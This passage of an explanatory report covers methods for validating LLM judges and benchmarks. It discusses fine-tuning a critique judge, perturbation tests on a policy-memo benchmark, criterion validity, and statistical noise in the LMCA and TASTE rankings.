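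The researchers then fine-tuned the judge on the expert ratings. The judge gave a single digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first, and training made digits near the expert's rating more likely. The judge's ranking errors on critiques it had not seen in training fell in all five splits of the data, and training closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger Anthropic model. In the split described above, no very weak critique scored 0.9 or more after training, whoever wrote it.

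The judge may have improved by learning to assess arguments, or by learning to give low scores to critiques in a model's style, which often deserve them in LMCA. The earlier gap between 29% and 10% is ambiguous too. The untrained judge may have given higher scores to fluent, confident prose, but LMCA's selection of model-written critiques also favoured weak ones that LLM judges overrate, perhaps because the judges miss their flaws regardless of style.

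To test whether style explained the improvement, the researchers reworded the critiques. Ratings from both the untrained and the trained judge barely changed, and the trained judge kept its advantage. The result was less clear for Mandarin translations, where the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. The researchers suspected that they had stopped training too early. On one split, the error on translations was 0.098 before training, 0.084 after the shorter training, and 0.055 after training four times as long. But the shorter training had already helped on that split, so this doesn't show that longer training would fix the two splits where it hurt.

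The researchers caution that a judge could rely on superficial cues that survive paraphrasing. For example, a reworded critique may still make the same number of points in the same order. Paraphrase and translation also test only whether the score stays the same when the wording changes, so a judge that always gave the same score would pass perfectly. The trained judge is clearly better than that, since its ratings agree more closely with the experts', but the experiment did not test whether its scores change when the argument changes and the style stays the same.

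LMCA contains material for that half. Two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs open with almost the same words. One says that the first premise already contains an "ought", and three raters gave it overall scores between 0 and 0.05. The other says this about the second premise, and the same raters gave it between 0.95 and 1. The better critique is also longer, because it explains its point, so the pair is not yet a fair test. Someone could cut it to the length of the weaker one and ask the raters whether it is still strong. The two would then differ mainly in which premise they criticize, and a judge that relied on style would score them about the same.

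Swapping the styles would test the effect of authorship more directly. People could rewrite the model-written critiques in their own words, and a model could rewrite the human-written ones. Raters would check that the arguments had not changed. If the judge's scores changed with the style, authorship was influencing them.

### A test for the memo benchmark

When a benchmark has several dimensions, each edit to an answer should change some scores and leave others alone. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one quality, to short texts such as summaries. LLM judges scored the edited texts on 11 criteria, and people checked which scores should change.

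GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, failed both halves of the test. When a summary contradicted its source, the score for contradictions fell by 3.68 points, as it should, but the score for fluency also fell by 2.80. Putting the sentences in the wrong order should have lowered the coherence score, but it fell by only 0.15. GPT-4 detected more of the intended changes but was more prone to changing scores that should have stayed the same. Telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently.

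These judges are old, but *Inside the Scorer* (2026) reports evidence of a similar problem in 25 open models that scored essays. The researchers altered each model's internal activity along a direction associated with one rubric. For all four rubrics that they could measure reliably, this changed scores in general, not just the score for that rubric. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so ordinary LLM judges may behave differently.

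The makers of the memo benchmark could test the scoring with the following edits. Each row shows how the scores should change if the definitions of accuracy, depth and clarity work as intended.

| Edit | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the sentences, keeping every claim and the length | Same | Same | Same |
| Repeat existing points in new words, adding 200 words | Same | Same | Same or lower |
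| Change last year's fare revenue from $12 million to $21 million | Lower | Same | Same |
| Change "free fares may raise ridership" to "free fares will raise ridership" | Lower | Same | Same |
| Change a finding about "two small towns" to one about "cities of every size" | Lower | Same | Same |
| Replace the paragraph on lost revenue with accurate background of equal length | Same | Lower | Same |
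| Replace a background paragraph with an equally long, accurate one on crowding | Same | Higher | Same |
| Use unexplained abbreviations and bury the recommendation in the middle | Same | Same | Lower |

The test needs the edit that should raise a score, because if every quality-changing edit made the memo worse, a judge could pass that half of the test by marking down any text with signs of editing. The makers should also count only score changes in the expected direction. Chen and colleagues' definition of sensitivity counts any change of verdict, so a judge that preferred exaggerated claims could appear sensitive.

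Some of these edits need care. The false revenue figure should be one that no later argument depends on. The repeated points should add no new claims, which was difficult even for single sentences in Chen and colleagues' study. Experts should compare the versions without knowing which is the original, and the makers should drop any edit whose effect the experts dispute. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND tool that generates such edits automatically. When the tool altered 16 records of AI agents' work so that they would break a rule, reviewers had to correct 14 of them.

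The judge's scores also vary between runs, so the makers should grade some unedited memos twice to see how much change to expect by chance. If repeated scores for the same memo have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the difference between two versions' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.57 from noise alone. Over 50 memos, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.08, so an average change of 0.3 points would be hard to explain as noise.

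Suppose the judge raises a memo's depth score by 0.6 points when 200 words of repetition are added, and lowers it by only 0.2 when the analysis of the missing revenue is removed. If the effects add up, a system could gain 0.4 points by replacing that analysis with repetition. The benchmark's makers could then rewrite the judge's instructions or try another judge, but they should confirm the improvement on new memos and new kinds of edit. Otherwise, the judge may handle these eight edits well but still reward other forms of padding.

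The test works only where experts agree on how an edit affects quality. For example, the benchmark's makers could delete a memo's argument that free buses are a matter of fairness. Some experts would say the memo had lost depth, and others that it had lost a distraction. The makers would have to drop that edit, so they would not learn how the judge treats the considerations that experts dispute most.

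## Comparing scores with outcomes and other measures

Testing a judge with edited memos only checks whether its scores change as people expect. Benchmark makers can also compare scores with a criterion, something the graders had no part in producing. If the two agree, that is evidence of criterion validity.

The criterion can be a later result. If a memo predicts that free fares will raise bus use by 20%, and the city then abolishes fares, the benchmark's makers can check the prediction by counting passengers a year later. The criterion can also be a related problem with a known answer, such as a policy with well-documented effects that another city tried long ago, or another measure of the same construct. Yang and colleagues cite research in mathematics education that checked judges' comparisons against ordinary exam marks.

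### When an outcome is a poor criterion

An outcome can be independent of the graders and still reveal little about quality. In court, for example, a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad. Yang and colleagues point out that if lawyers had to pick which of two briefs the winning party had filed, a grading method that did well might only be detecting the stronger case.

Suppose the result of a case depends on the quality of the brief, the facts and luck, all unrelated to one another. If quality correlates with the result at 0.3 and the facts correlate with it at 0.8, a grader that measures quality perfectly will correlate with the result at only 0.3, and one that ignores the writing and assesses the facts will look far better, at 0.8. More cases would make both figures more precise but would not change which grader looks better. The benchmark's makers would have to hold the facts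 constant, for instance by having several lawyers write for the same side of one case and showing each brief to a different panel of retired judges.

Citations are a similarly doubtful criterion for research. *TastyBench* (2025) tests research taste, which includes choosing good projects, by asking language models which papers gain citations fastest. Leading models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure. A paper on a fashionable topic can gain citations quickly whatever its merits, so a model with good taste could still score poorly.

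The scores must also not influence the criterion. If a city spends more on policies recommended in high-scoring memos, those policies may succeed because of the extra funding, and the scores will seem to predict success that they helped cause.

### Arguments about problems with known answers

For some problems, people can both look up the right answer and judge the arguments others gave for theirs. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) used such problems to test whether people who pick the better-reasoned argument also tend to pick the more accurate answer. Eighteen teams of 5 to 21 people had 48 hours to solve problems that included syllogisms, probability puzzles and estimating the number of sweets in a jar. The final dataset has 279 written arguments on 17 problems.

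Two groups of raters then saw pairs of arguments about the same problem and chose the better justified one. The 218 novices were online workers, and the six experts had postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning and had graded students' work. When one solution was more accurate than the other, novices chose the argument for it 62.2% of the time and experts 74.4%. The experts saw only nine of the problems, which suited their training. On the arguments that both groups judged, the figures were 66% for novices and 76% for experts.

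These results support the assumption that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions, which LMCA relies on but cannot test. The raters also did more than reward length. An argument's accuracy correlated at 0.41 with how often experts preferred it, at 0.34 with how often novices preferred it, and at 0.27 with its word count.

For several reasons, this may not carry over to questions with no known solution. The experts did better on problems that more teams had solved. They were right 86% to 96% of the time on six problems where about three-quarters or more of the teams' answers were correct, and 65% and 72% of the time on two where about six in ten were correct.

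On the ninth problem, only 7% of the answers were correct, and the experts were right 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In this problem, a stranger with no flying licence belongs to one of two groups of 100 people. In group A, 20% have a licence, and in group B, 60% do. Since 80 people in A and 40 in B have no licence, the chance that the stranger is from A is 80/120, or 67%. One team explained this in a few lines. Another gave a longer, more technical-looking argument that wrote out Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating probabilities, but applied it to a stranger who does have a licence and answered 25%.

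The experts may therefore have recognised correct answers rather than good reasoning. In the example Marcoci and colleagues print, each team's answers appear beside its reasoning, so a rater who had solved the puzzle could choose the team that got it right. Raters could not judge a critique of utilitarianism this way, because it has no correct answer to check.

The experts also agreed with each other more than their accuracy would explain. If two experts are each right 74.4% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they should agree on about 62% of pairs, or somewhat more because some problems were easier than others. They agreed on 81%. That figure includes pairs with equally accurate solutions, where accuracy can't explain any agreement. The experts may have shared a sound preference for clear explanations, or a bias.

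Automatic graders are also less reliable on unfamiliar problems. Marcoci and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict raters' choices from features of the wording. Its predictions tracked accuracy better than word count did on new arguments about familiar problems, but at best about as well on unfamiliar ones.

A closer test for LMCA could use DTBench's decision theory questions, because they have known answers. The makers could collect arguments for right and wrong answers, delete the stated answers, and check whether graders still prefer the arguments for the right ones. They should choose questions that the graders cannot easily solve on their own.

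### Research ideas before and after the experiments

A research proposal can be partly checked once someone has carried it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that experts had rated in an earlier study. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had written the other 24. Each researcher named their preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them.

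They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote papers of at least four pages. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed each idea. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | After | Change | AI ideas, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
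| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four dimensions, but their final scores were lower on all four. The final differences could be due to chance because there were only 43 ideas, but the AI ideas' scores fell by more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference is statistically significant on every dimension. Anyone who had used the first scores to compare the two would have been much too confident in the model's ideas.

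The first scores also predicted the later scores of individual ideas poorly. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between an idea's scores before and after the work, and a moderately negative one for the excitement scores of AI ideas. These correlations are imprecise, because with 24 ideas, chance alone can produce a correlation of about 0.4 in either direction.

Reviewers of the proposals had to guess whether a method would work, and some explicitly assumed it would, while reviewers of the papers could see the results. The paper reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Changes to the ideas explain little of the fall in scores, because the researchers altered only about three details of each idea, such as the dataset or the sample size. For six AI ideas, a planned evaluation by people was removed. That evaluation had made at least one of the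 ideas more exciting to reviewers, but excluding all six ideas from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

The main limitation is that the outcome measure is itself a set of reviews. The second group of reviewers came from a similar population and used a similar form, so a taste shared across the field would affect both rounds. Reviewers may also have applied different standards in the two rounds. The overall score of the human ideas fell by 0.63 although their other three scores barely changed, perhaps because reviewers expect more of a finished paper than of a plan.

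The AI ideas lost about a point for novelty after they were tested, though testing an idea does not make it less original. The reviewers may have understood the methods better once they saw them in use, or disappointing results may have lowered every score through a halo effect. A measured result, such as the gain in accuracy over a standard method, would be a more independent criterion for effectiveness, but there is no such measurement for excitement.

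The quality of the work could also have differed between the AI and human ideas. Reviewers scored both almost equally on code and faithfulness to the original idea, but the researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and newer models may propose better ones. The same basic doubt applies to TASTE, because its gold labels record researchers' opinions of proposals before anyone had run the experiments.

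### Overlap with general ability

Benchmark scores can match a criterion well just because some models are better than others at most things. Those models will probably write better memos and also do better on whatever test the benchmark's makers use as the criterion.

*Safetywashing* (2024) examined whether AI safety benchmarks measure something distinct from general capability. The researchers combined models' results on general benchmarks into a single capabilities score and compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. Truthfulness scores, for example, rose strongly with capability, while scores for bias and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) were much less related to it. A developer could therefore present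 an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety.

Benchmark scores are expected to correlate with general ability if that ability is part of the construct. Judging an argument takes reading and reasoning, so a benchmark for it would be suspect if capable models did badly. In the 2025 version of LMCA, Cooper and colleagues found that the ranking broadly matched the models' general capabilities. On the ranking measure, GPT-5 had an error of 0.080 and GPT-3.5 had an error of 0.158, close to the 0.173 for random ratings.

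A correlation with general ability is a problem if the benchmark is supposed to measure something separate from ability. A model that knows more facts will make fewer false statements without being any more honest, so an honesty test that mainly rewards knowledge measures the wrong thing. In the memo benchmark, we should expect accuracy to rise with general ability, but we should be suspicious if a score for willingness to give officials unwelcome news rose just as steeply.

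Benchmark makers can estimate how closely a score and a criterion are related apart from general ability. If x is the score, y the criterion and g a measure of general ability, their partial correlation is:

(r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

Suppose systems' depth scores correlate at 0.70 with how useful officials later find their advice, and depth scores and usefulness each correlate at 0.80 with general ability. The partial correlation between depth scores and usefulness, controlling for general ability, is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or 0.17, so a general benchmark would predict usefulness about as well as the depth scores. If the depth scores correlated with usefulness at 0.85 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.58, and they would add a good deal to the prediction. But with only 10 systems, either estimate would be very rough.

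Another approach is to look for something that improves general results but not the score being tested. By 2025, training models to reason at length had greatly improved their mathematics and coding. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without such reasoning on LMCA. Reasoning lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The largest change was 0.015, so LMCA did not simply measure whatever that training had improved. Cooper and colleagues suspect that training on problems with checkable answers did not carry over to conceptual ones.

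In August 2026, the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which is mostly LMCA, still ranked some models differently from other benchmarks. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many outside benchmarks but not on the index. This is weak evidence that the index measures a distinct skill, since a small difference in scores is enough to reorder closely matched models.

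### Comparing results on LMCA and TASTE

LMCA and TASTE both test whether models judge written work as experts do, but the same models don't necessarily lead on both. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index at its launch, 73.6, but came eleventh of 19 on TASTE. The table compares the TASTE results of three leading models from that summer with their scores on a general index from Artificial Analysis (2026).

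| Model | General index | TASTE, predicting a researcher's preference | TASTE, giving its own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 48% | 47% |

Opus 5 scores nine points below Fable 5 in the main version of TASTE, but two points above it in the second version, where the models give their own judgement. The second version may be the fairer comparison with LMCA, where models also give their own ratings.

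The index does not establish that Opus 5 is the best model on LMCA. If Opus 5 scores about 97 on DTBench, its index score of 73.6 could come from 67 on LMCA and 70 on ACCoRD, or from 60 on LMCA and 90 on ACCoRD. The index score is still fairly precise, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. If another model has a similar margin and the two models' errors are unrelated, a gap of about 3 points between their index scores would be hard to explain by chance.

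TASTE is much less precise. With 92 independent pairs, the 95% margin for a score of 60% is:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 0.10

Fable 5's true accuracy could therefore be from 50% to 70%. Opus 5 scored 51%, so its range is 41% to 61%. Because both models judged the same pairs, a better test uses only the pairs that exactly one model got right. The nine-point gap is about eight pairs. Suppose Fable 5 was right on 19 of 30 such pairs and Opus 5 on the other 11. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 20% of the time. The gap would be statistically significant only if there were 12 or fewer such pairs.

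The pairs are not independent either, so the real margins are wider. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and misjudging one of them could lower a model's score by 11 percentage points. When Baig and colleagues excluded those 40 pairs, Grok 4.5's score fell from 58% to 45%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 56% to 40%.

The 19 models' scores vary about as much as they would if every model had guessed. Independent guesses on 92 pairs would give a standard deviation of about 5.2 points and typically put the best and worst models about 19 points apart. The actual standard deviation is 5.1, and Fable 5 is 19 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. There may still be real differences, because models often make the same choices, which would bring their scores closer together than independent guesses would. But the order of two neighbouring models doesn't support any conclusion, and even the nine-point gap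 between Fable 5 and Opus 5 is too small to support one.

The noise also makes it impossible to tell whether LMCA and TASTE measure the same skill, because the two rankings could look unrelated even if the same skill determined both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true nine-point gap between two models, TASTE would need roughly 280 independent pairs if one model was right and the other wrong on 30% of them, and about 480 if this happened on half.
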